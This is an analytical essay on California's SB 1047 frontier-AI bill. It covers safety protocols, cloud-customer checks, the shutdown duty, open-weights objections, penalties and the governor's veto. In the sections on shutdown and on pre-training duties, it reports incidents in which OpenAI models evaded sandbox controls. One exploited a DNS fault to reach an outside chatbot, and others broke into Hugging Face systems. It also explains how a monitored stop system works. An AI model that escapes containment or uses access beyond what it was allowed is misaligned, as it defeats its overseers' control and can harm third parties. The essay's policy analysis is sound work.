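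Much of this material was still immature in 2024. NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, had published its first draft on misuse in July, weeks before the legislature passed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, had complained that the necessary standards did not exist. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) pointed to the NIST draft and the companies' own commitments, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. That is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but a developer writing its first protocol would still have had little established practice to copy.

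Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under existing law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence can cover harm from a stolen model or one that a company uses only internally. He also warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. SB 1047 would have partly countered that incentive by requiring a developer's protocol to include a procedure for testing the model for dangers.

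### No approval needed

No official had to approve the protocol or the training run. Once the developer had decided for itself that it met the requirements, published the redacted protocol and sent it to the attorney general, it could begin training immediately. The attorney general had no duty to reply or to read the document.

Under SB 1047, a developer could go ahead with training unless the state took it to court and persuaded a judge to intervene. Under a licensing scheme, the developer would have needed approval first. In the United States, for example, a company generally cannot legally sell a new drug until it has persuaded the Food and Drug Administration to approve it.

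Supporters stressed this difference. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban models above a certain amount of compute. In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener contrasted the bill with the licensing approach that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023.

This lighter approach would have left developers less certain of their position than licensed companies, which know that the regulator has accepted their plans. A developer under SB 1047 would have spent more than $100 million on computing without official confirmation that its protocol was good enough. It might have learned that the protocol fell short only when the attorney general sued.

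### Checks on cloud customers

Section 22604 placed separate duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, such as cloud providers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures for establishing who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing power for. The payment details included the bank, card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If a customer repeatedly bought this much computing power, the operator had to check the information and repeat the assessment before each use.

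The operator also had to log the internet addresses that the customer used to reach or administer the cluster, with the time of each access, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. It had to keep records of its compliance for seven years and provide them to the attorney general on request. The sponsors said this meant records of what the operator had done, not the customer files themselves. To limit the collection of personal data, an operator could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's.

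An operator that concluded from these checks that its customer was about to train a covered model would not have had to refuse the business, notify the state or ask to see the safety and security protocol. The operator's records would mainly have helped the attorney general investigate later, for example if a developer had denied training a covered model.

The duties applied only to clusters at or above the bill's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Building a cluster at that threshold would take about 101,000 H100 chips, based on their rated speed for 16-bit numbers. It would need 11.6 days at its theoretical peak to reach 10^26 operations, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of peak. A cluster half that size would fall below the threshold but could still train a covered model in 58 days at 40% of its peak. A developer willing to wait an extra month could therefore have rented from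 an operator with no duty to check.

### Three months before a $180 million run

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a company planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September, using 30,000 rented B200 chips. If the chips sustained 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the run would take about 86 days. At an average market price of $2.92 per chip-hour, it would cost $180 million.

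On 1 June, the company cannot be certain that the model will be a covered model, because the price that counts is the one at the start of training. But the average price would have to fall below about $1.62 an hour to bring the cost under $100 million, so the company should prepare on the assumption that the law applies. It would probably spend June studying existing models and writing threat profiles, and the rest of the summer building the security controls and turning its forecasts into a protocol. On 1 September, it needs to have:

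- security controls already working on the cluster and on the storage that will hold copies of the weights, with well-funded attackers in mind;
- a working way to carry out a full shutdown;
- a finished protocol that meets all nine requirements, including a testing procedure for a model that nobody has yet seen;
- senior staff whose job is to make employees and contractors follow the protocol, and to monitor and report on it;
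- the redacted protocol on public display, a copy with the attorney general, and the full version on file with a system for recording changes;
- any further measures that a careful developer would take in light of the forecasts.

Before training, the developer would not have needed test results for the new model, a finding that it was safe, an auditor's report or anyone's permission. It would have needed the test results and the safety assessment only before release or wider use.

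The cloud provider might have had to check the developer's identity, depending on how the cluster's capacity was measured. At the chips' rated speed for 16-bit numbers, 30,000 B200s have a capacity of about 6.8 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the limit. For 8-bit numbers, the capacity doubles to about 1.35 × 10^20, which is above it. The bill did not specify a number format, but "theoretical maximum" suggests using the faster one, so the provider would have been wise to make the checks.

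## What did the shutdown requirement cover?

Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training. Section 22602(k) of the final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and covered model derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so the developer had to be able to shut down every copy running on its machines and the products it had built around the model.

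The bill's phrase "cessation of operation" did not mean deletion. A developer could stop a model, keep the weights and restart it later, subject to the general rule against using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill did not define "promptly". The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that developers could choose their own shutdown method.

The bill is less clear about how much had to stop at once. Suppose a company runs three covered models and one of them malfunctions. The sponsors describe a full shutdown as stopping "all covered models" and derivatives under the developer's control, which would take all three offline. But the bill refers elsewhere to "a shutdown of the covered model", in the singular, and the duty arose separately for each model. The more natural reading is therefore that only the malfunctioning model and its derivatives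 had to stop, which is also more practical.

### A capability, not a command

The shutdown provision did not require a developer to use this capability, and it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. (Newsom moved towards such a state power in 2026.) But the bill required a developer to follow its own safety and security protocol, so the shutdown conditions in that protocol could have obliged it to shut a model down. If a company had promised in its protocol to shut down a model that gained unauthorized internet access, it would have broken the law by letting the model keep running.

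This would have given developers an incentive to promise little. A company could have reserved shutdown for extreme emergencies, but without other strong protections, its protocol might have failed the reasonable care standard.

The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction. Earlier drafts were more explicit about what a court could order. According to a summary by the law firm Foley, the July version allowed court orders to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it. The final text mentioned only "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court thought appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, but only in a lawsuit over a violation of the bill. Even an urgent application to a court takes hours or days, so a lawsuit would have been a poor substitute for an emergency shutdown power.

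A developer that lacked the shutdown capability would have risked an injunction but not necessarily a fine, because civil penalties for developers' safety violations required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing power used in training, or $18 million if that computing power cost $180 million.

### The open-weights objection

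People who publish or use open models objected to the shutdown duty more than to almost anything else in the bill, because a developer cannot switch off copies of its weights on other people's computers. If the law had required developers to do that, they could have complied only by not publishing their weights.

The California Legislature's first draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (February 2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not say that the person had to be the developer, so publishers of models had reason to worry that the duty extended to copies held by others. The duty lapsed once the developer determined that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, which would have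 helped the publisher of a harmless model. The definition was unchanged in the Legislature's draft of 16 April.

The California Legislature's draft of 5 June narrowed the definition to machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models provided under a license that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. That roughly describes an open license, which anyone can accept by downloading the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion difficult to interpret and "altogether insufficient", and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm.

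Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed a simpler definition. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself. It assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

The committee's wording did not quite match its explanation, because it limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on "a covered model". A downloaded copy would have counted as a derivative, so the committee's intention was fairly clear, but a cautious developer could still have worried about the missing limit. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reproduced the committee's wording in a note that also used the term "kill switch".

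The final text applied the control limit to covered models as well. It also replaced "any of the following" with "all of the following". Under the June wording, "any" could have let a developer able to stop only its training run argue that it was capable of a full shutdown.

These changes resolved the objection as originally made. According to the sponsors' summary, once a developer releases a model's weights, other people's copies are outside the developer's control and the shutdown requirement does not apply to them.

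The bill could still have deterred some open releases indirectly, because its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm applied to open models too. A company that publishes a model's weights loses the safeguard of being able to withdraw it, which a company selling access through its own servers keeps, so it needs better evidence that the model is safe. This would have made little difference for a plainly harmless model, but it could have changed the decision to release a borderline one. The same deterrent would exist without a shutdown clause, under any law that requires developers to take account of risks they cannot reverse.

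Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled also had a safety drawback. If an open model proved dangerous after release, the developer could not have shut down the copies already in circulation. For open models, the bill therefore depended on the developer assessing the risks correctly before release.

### Critical infrastructure

When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical security, economic security, public health or safety in California. The clause did not forbid a shutdown that would cause such a disruption.

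A careful developer would have had to prepare for a shutdown well before any emergency, by working out which customers used the model for essential services, how to warn them, and what they could switch to.

The clause fits awkwardly with the definition, because a developer that leaves one copy running to keep a power grid stable has not stopped "all" the derivatives it controls. The two provisions are compatible if the developer may shut copies down in stages, or if its protocol provides for a partial shutdown when a full one would do more harm than good.

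### The cloud operator's switch

Section 22604(a)(6) placed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models, whether or not those were covered models.

The operator can stop a model without understanding it, by cutting the power or the network connection or by suspending the customer's account. This second switch would be valuable if an intruder, or the model itself, had disabled the developer's controls, but it could also stop a customer's unrelated work. The bill did not require operators to weigh the effect on critical infrastructure or to use the switch in any particular circumstances.

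The penalties were small. An operator without the shutdown capability would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. At $2.92 per chip-hour, a customer renting 30,000 chips pays about $88,000 an hour, which is more than the maximum first fine. A developer training in its own data center would have had no separate operator who could also shut down the model.

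### Testing the limits

An incident at OpenAI shows how the duty would have applied to a training run that behaves unexpectedly. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

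If SB 1047 had been in force and had covered the model, OpenAI would have needed the ability to stop that training. Its protocol would have determined whether it had to use that ability. A full shutdown would have been excessive, because it would also have stopped every public copy of the model. A sensible protocol would let staff stop a single job or a group of jobs and reserve full shutdown for failures they could not contain. OpenAI's actual response fell between these options, as it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

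A model that a developer runs on its own machines for hospitals is clearly under the developer's control. The developer would have had to be able to shut it down, but also to consider what would happen to patients. If the danger came from an attacker using the same model elsewhere, the developer could cut off the public first and give hospitals time to move to another system. The developer would have much less reason to wait if the model was giving the hospitals dangerous advice.

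The shutdown duty would not have extended to stolen weights. A thief's copy is still a copy of the covered model, but the developer does not control it in any ordinary sense. The bill dealt with theft mainly through its security and incident-reporting duties. If the thief rented a large enough cluster, the cluster's operator might also have been able to stop the copy. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief could easily have stayed below the level at which the operator's duties began.

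A model can attack other people's computers without leaving its developer's machines. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, shutting the model down there prevents it from giving further instructions, but any programs it has already planted elsewhere may keep running.

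The bill did not define "controlled", and the least certain case is a copy that a business partner hosts. If the developer rents the partner's servers and manages the model itself, it controls the copy. If the partner holds the weights and runs its own service, control might depend on whether the developer has a contractual right or technical means to stop the service. The February draft mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final version dropped those words.

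This uncertainty created a poor incentive, because a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up control over a partner's copy. The duty to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks partly offset this incentive, since a developer would have struggled to defend giving a partner a dangerous model that it could not withdraw.

### How fast developers can stop a model

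In 2024, a developer could reasonably have asked what a prompt shutdown would look like in practice, and OpenAI has since described one example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out its safeguards from training to public release, and its *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks and stops its research jobs. That system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

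Control Room can stop a job without changing the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that every job needs permission to have the model produce output. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is working to reduce. The check happens in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. This is close to the Assembly committee's suggestion of putting the capability into the equipment around a model.

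The system also stops output if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. This design is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money, but it would be risky for a model that hospitals rely on, because any fault in the switch would cut them off without warning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline.

Control Room would therefore have met only part of SB 1047's requirement. A full shutdown also included the public copies under OpenAI's control and the initial training run. During that run, the computer mostly adjusts the weights using stored data and does not run the model to produce output in the way that Control Room checks. But stopping the training run should be easier, because staff can cancel the job and lose only the work since the last saved copy of the weights.

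The decision to stop can take much longer than the stop itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In the September incident, two and a half hours passed between the start of human review and the stop. A faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little of that time. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down promptly but left them to set their own deadline for deciding to shut down.

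## Why act before training, and how far did the final bill do so?

SB 1047 originally required developers to assess a model's dangers before training it and barred them from starting if the risk was unreasonable. The version that reached the governor required them to prepare before training but left the assessment of the model until later. The change followed a long argument about what anyone can know, or usefully do, about a model that does not exist yet.

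### The case for early duties

The simplest reason to act before training is that someone may try to steal a model's weights once they are valuable, and a developer that only then starts building defenses is too late. The bill's first draft, dated 7 February 2024, required developers to protect against theft, malicious use and "inadvertent release or escape" of the weights before training began.

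The model itself might also do damage during training. The February draft banned developers from starting a risky training run and from releasing a risky model. The release ban concerned what "an individual" might do with the model, but the training ban concerned what "an individual, or the covered model itself" might do. The drafters were evidently worried that a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company could use it.

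Companies also use models internally before releasing them, for example to write code. The bill came to cover this use only gradually. The February draft required safeguards before "commercial, public, or widespread use", and the ban that the Assembly's privacy committee proposed in June applied only to commercial or public use. The final text extended the ban to any purpose not exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company could not have let its own engineers rely on a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it never sold access. But internal use is a better argument for checking a model after training than before it, and the final bill required developers to assess the model only after training.

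Tests also need planning. A developer may have to find specialists in biological weapons, decide which results would be alarming and work out how to respond. It can make those decisions more freely before it has spent $100 million on the model. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic said one benefit of the bill was that it would give companies a real incentive to plan their precautions in time for the risks. Wiener told a legislative hearing that developers should do a basic safety evaluation before training and again before release, according to a transcript published by the news organization CalMatters.

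The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a broader argument from CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS argued that AI advances faster than lawmakers can respond, that new systems' abilities are difficult to predict, and that models spread quickly. It concluded that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". This argument supports passing laws early but does not settle whether the duties should begin before training or before release.

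The committee also reprinted a 2023 open letter that went much further than SB 1047. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". It quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to "get independent review before starting to train future systems". OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill required no outside review before training.

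### The case against

In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not do what the early drafts required, because the certainty needed to certify a model's safety was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (CalChamber, 2024). It later called the requirement a "catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to find out whether it was dangerous, but could not train it until it had found out.

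The Chamber was right about the difficulty of judging a model before training but overstated the consequence. The February draft required a developer to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it could still train the model after meeting the duties on security, shutdown and planning, and then test the finished model to see whether it could rule them out after all. The greater obstacle was the separate ban on starting a run while an unreasonable risk remained, because a developer with no good estimate of the risk could not have been sure it was obeying the ban.

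As a shortcut, the drafts let a developer certify a planned model if it would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests) than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that had already qualified. This might have helped companies some way behind the leaders. It would have been little use to a company training the most capable model yet, since the purpose of such a run is to outperform existing models.

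Another objection was that companies would comply on paper without making their models safer. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) warned that the state might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and so impose rules that were burdensome, ineffective or both. As evidence, it cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan similar to the protocol SB 1047 would have required. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet many ambiguities emerged when the company first applied it to a product launch.

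Anthropic's experience is good evidence against writing the details of such plans into law, but weaker evidence against requiring a plan, because the company discovered the ambiguities by trying to follow its own. Anthropic drew the same distinction and supported a legal duty to write and publish a plan.

Critics also argued that the law should regulate how people use AI. The Chamber wanted the user who intended harm to be liable, because a developer could not foresee every misuse. Anthropic replied in its July letter that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

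The final bill followed Anthropic's position in this argument. Section 22606(c) would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to its products. Laws against misuse would have stayed in force, but they do little when the culprit is a thief in another country or when a model causes damage without any user.

In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the latest amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

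### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, which is an example of risk before release. In response, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The incident supports part of the case for early duties. No customer was involved, so a law covering only customers' uses would not have applied. OpenAI also needed monitoring and a way to stop the job in place before the problem arose. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. A developer can take that precaution without knowing what its model will be able to do, which weakens the objection that nothing useful can be done until there is a model to test.

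Under SB 1047, the duty to assess a covered model and the ban on using a dangerous one did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation. During those stages, the public would have depended for protection mainly on the measures the developer had put in place before training and on the duty to report safety incidents.

But the incident does not show that precautions must be ready before the initial run. OpenAI was training an agent to search for information, which normally happens in post-training, when a model already has considerable abilities. A law that required containment by the start of post-training would have dealt with this case just as well. The main advantage of the earlier date is practical, because the start of the initial run is easy to identify and the developer has not yet spent most of its money.

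The model had limited access and used it to consult a chatbot, so the episode also should not be treated as a narrowly avoided catastrophe. Opponents of regulation could point out that OpenAI detected the problem and chose to pause. But one company's response to an incident that its own monitoring caught is weak evidence of how a less careful developer would behave.

### From "reasonably exclude" to reasonable care

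The February draft required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and considering what later modifications might add. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

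The California Legislature's draft of 8 April kept this test but protected developers that made honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly cleared a model in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

On 16 April, the determination became a "limited duty exemption". The California Legislature's marked-up text of that date also changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could skip the judgment and accept the full set of duties. A developer that wanted the exemption still had to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities.

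The California Legislature's draft of 5 June replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". It also narrowed the bill's scope by introducing the $100 million cost threshold and removing a clause from earlier versions. That clause had covered models trained with less compute if they could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024.

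In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed abolishing the exemption. It found the arrangement confusing, because developers would be assessing a model that did not yet exist, and it quoted the Chamber's complaint about the catch-22. It also raised its own objection that, since the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, fully exempting some of them made little sense.

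The committee's text also replaced the ban on starting a risky training run with a duty to take other reasonable measures to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks. Together, the two changes meant that every developer of a covered model had to prepare, however harmless it expected the model to be, but none had to establish beforehand that training would be safe.

The last major change came in August, when "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The Assembly's appropriations committee agreed to the change on 15 August. The Legislature's record of the bill's versions lists amendments on 19 August and a final set on 22 August.

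| Version | Judgment about the model before training | Explicit ban on starting a risky run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Developer must decide whether it can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | Yes |
| 16 April | Same test, but only for a developer that wants the exemption | Yes |
| 5 June | Exemption requires "reasonable assurance" | Yes |
| Committee text, 18 June | No exemption; the protocol must provide "reasonable assurance" | No |
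| Final text, August | No exemption; the protocol must meet the duty of "reasonable care" | No |

The same developer would have fared differently under the three standards. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could hardly "reasonably exclude" that possibility, especially since it also had to rule out a model that might come close to having that ability. Under reasonable assurance, it might have argued that 95% confidence was enough, though this would have been hard to defend for a weapon of mass destruction. Under reasonable care, the 5% estimate would not have settled whether the developer complied, because a court would also have considered what it did about the risk, such as adding tests during training or removing dangerous material from the training data.

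A weak form of the ban on risky training may have survived in the final text. The protocol had to be good enough to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A careful developer would not train a model if it had strong evidence that no available precaution would make the model acceptably safe, so a court could have found a duty not to train it. Such cases would probably have been rare, because the evidence would have to come from forecasts and earlier models.

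### Anthropic's two letters

In a July letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the appropriations committee, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It mainly asked them to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

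Anthropic accepted state action before any harm had occurred if a company failed to develop, publish or carry out a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public. But it objected to officials suing over whether a plan was good enough when nothing had gone wrong.

One of Anthropic's smaller requests concerned the timing of the duties. Drafts up to June required a developer, before training, to describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic called this impractical because a training run can last several months and a company cannot specify all its tests that far ahead. The final bill still required the protocol to identify a testing procedure before training, but the detailed records for outsiders were due only before release or wider use. This division was sensible, since a developer can plan its approach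 early and choose the exact tests once it knows more about the model.

Legislators also dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provisions, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had requested all three changes. Legislators kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Wiener said in a statement quoted by Pluribus News that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for, but that he believed they addressed its core concerns.

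In a letter of 21 August signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic placed the new text about halfway between the original bill and the company's own version. It judged that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. The first benefit it listed was that every large developer would have to adopt a safety plan and be honest with the public about it, a requirement it thought had "very little downside". It also expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

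In its letter, Anthropic still had reservations about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency's guidance for developers would not have been binding, but its rules for auditors would have been. Auditors would have had to check compliance with all of section 22603, including the parts that depended on a standard of reasonable care. Anthropic feared that officials might use the audits to impose requirements indirectly, or that auditors would neglect the most important safety measures. It thought these burdens would be manageable if the executive branch used good judgment.

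Anthropic criticized SB 1047 more harshly in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, the law California passed the year after the veto. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." That phrase fits the early drafts better than the final bill, which required a shutdown capability and security against sophisticated attackers but let developers choose their own methods and tests.

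### Penalties

Section 22606 would have capped a developer's civil penalty at 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. The bill covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million to train, so these caps would always have been above $10 million and $30 million.

These penalties applied only from 1 January 2026, and only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The damage did not have to amount to critical harm, so a single injury could have been enough. If a developer neglected its security and someone stole the weights, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for the theft itself, without waiting for the thief to misuse the model. The developer might have replied that copying weights is not theft of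 property, but weights are valuable and companies treat them as trade secrets.

The penalties were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, a $5 million security measure cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 1%. If the loss would bring the developer only the maximum first penalty on a $100 million run, the measure saves it an expected $200,000, far less than the measure costs. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. If a court made the developer pay for the entire loss, the expected saving would be $10 million, and the measure would be worth buying.

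Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than that. The bill would have made it harder for a developer to use a subsidiary to limit that amount. It required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would prevent recovery.

### Could the state have acted before any harm?

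The condition about harm would have ruled out penalties for most failures to prepare. A company that began training without a protocol would have broken the law on the first day. But a model that has barely begun training can do almost nothing, so the attorney general would have struggled to argue that the violation posed an imminent risk to public safety.

Section 22606, however, listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" in a separate paragraph that did not require harm or imminent risk. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires. The natural reading is that the attorney general could have asked for either as soon as a developer violated the bill. Anthropic read it the same way in August, and called the power "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than before.

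In the February and April drafts, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but the paragraph on penalties had no such condition. The privacy committee's June analysis still described injunctions as limited in this way. By the end of August, the condition applied to penalties instead. Campus Technology's report that legislators had narrowed enforcement before harm occurred was right about penalties, but the final bill gave the attorney general a clearer basis for seeking an early injunction than the first draft had.

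The attorney general probably could not sue before training started. The bill allowed suits "for a violation", and a company with no protocol did not violate the bill until it began to train a covered model. Courts can sometimes forbid a violation that is about to happen, but the bill did not expressly provide for this.

An early lawsuit would have been easiest to win if the developer had no protocol, or had one with no testing procedure, because a judge could readily check either. The judge could have halted the training run until the developer fixed the problem. A dispute over whether a detailed protocol met the standard of reasonable care would have been much harder to win, because both sides would have needed experts to predict how an unfinished model would behave.

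The attorney general would also have had to learn of the violation. If a developer sent in a weak protocol, the document would have been evidence, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted text. Failure to send one would have been harder to notice, since the bill did not separately require companies to announce a training run. The first compliance statement was not due until 30 days after the developer released the model or used it for something beyond training and evaluation. Until then, the state would have depended largely on whistleblowers, incident reports and any records it requested from cloud companies.

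Where the attorney general did have a case, an injunction could have cost a developer more than a fine. A company renting 30,000 chips at $2.92 per chip per hour pays about $2.1 million a day. If a court halted the company's $180 million training run and the company had no other use for the chips, within nine days the rent on them would exceed $18 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation.

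## What reasons did the governor give for the veto?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 with a day to spare. He had until 30 September to decide, and if he had done nothing the bill would have become law without his signature, according to Lazzaro (2024), in *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills*. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom did not set out his argument in steps, but it comes to five premises:

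1. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous as the models the bill targeted, or more so.
2. Thresholds based on cost and computing power miss those models.
3. A law with this gap could give the public "a false sense of security".
4. The same thresholds burden harmless uses of large systems, because they ignore whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.
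5. Regulation has to rest on evidence about where AI is heading, and it has to keep pace with the technology.

The bill's text supports Newsom's point about thresholds, since the developer of a protein model that cost $5 million to train would have had no duties before training. Whether such a model could be as dangerous as a large one is a factual question, and Newsom gave no example. Even if he was right, this point would not justify the veto on its own, because a law that misses some dangers may be better than no law.

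### When is a gap a reason to reject a law?

Almost every safety law leaves some dangers out. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists 17 bills on generative AI that Newsom signed in the month before the veto. Most dealt with one narrow problem, such as deceptive election advertisements or digital copies of dead performers. In the veto message, he cited such bills with approval for "regulating specific, known risks". The fact that a ban on deceptive election videos does nothing about AI-assisted fraud is no reason to veto it.

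Newsom worried that the bill could make people believe the state had AI under control and pay too little attention to small models. A gap in a law counts against it if the law makes the uncovered danger worse. But this complacency would justify a veto on safety grounds only if it did more harm than the bill would have prevented.

Suppose, for illustration, that large models carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and small ones 1%, and that the bill would cut the risk from large models to 1.5%. The bill would do net harm only if complacency raised the risk from small models above 1.5%, an increase of more than half. If small models instead carried a 4% risk, an increase of an eighth would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore stronger the more dangerous small models are. But Newsom offered no evidence that the public would misread the bill, and wrote only that it "could" have this effect.

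Newsom's case about complacency would be easier to make if the bill had protected nobody, because any complacency it caused would then be a harm with no benefit to offset it. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the bill's requirements "security theater". Newsom could not consistently argue this, because he wrote in the same message that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and adopting one was among the bill's central requirements.

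SB 1047 would not have legally blocked a better law, which is another way a partial law can do harm. Section 22608 of the final text, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), made the bill's duties cumulative with those under other laws, so the legislature could have added rules for small models the following year. Legislators might have lost interest after passing one AI safety law. That is a reasonable political worry, but Newsom did not raise it.

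By late September it was too late to widen the bill, since a governor cannot rewrite one. Newsom could either sign a law for large models, which might be widened later, or leave the state without such a law until the legislature passed another bill. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that he would have welcomed the criticism "when there was time to make changes to the bill". His complaint is fair, because a governor who thought the bill too narrow could have asked for a wider one in the spring, or signed this one and asked for an addition.

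### Too narrow and too broad

Wiener also complained that, by Newsom's account, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true if larger models are not always more dangerous, because a threshold based on size can then cover low-risk models and miss dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Covered | Covered unnecessarily |
| Small | Missed | Exempt |

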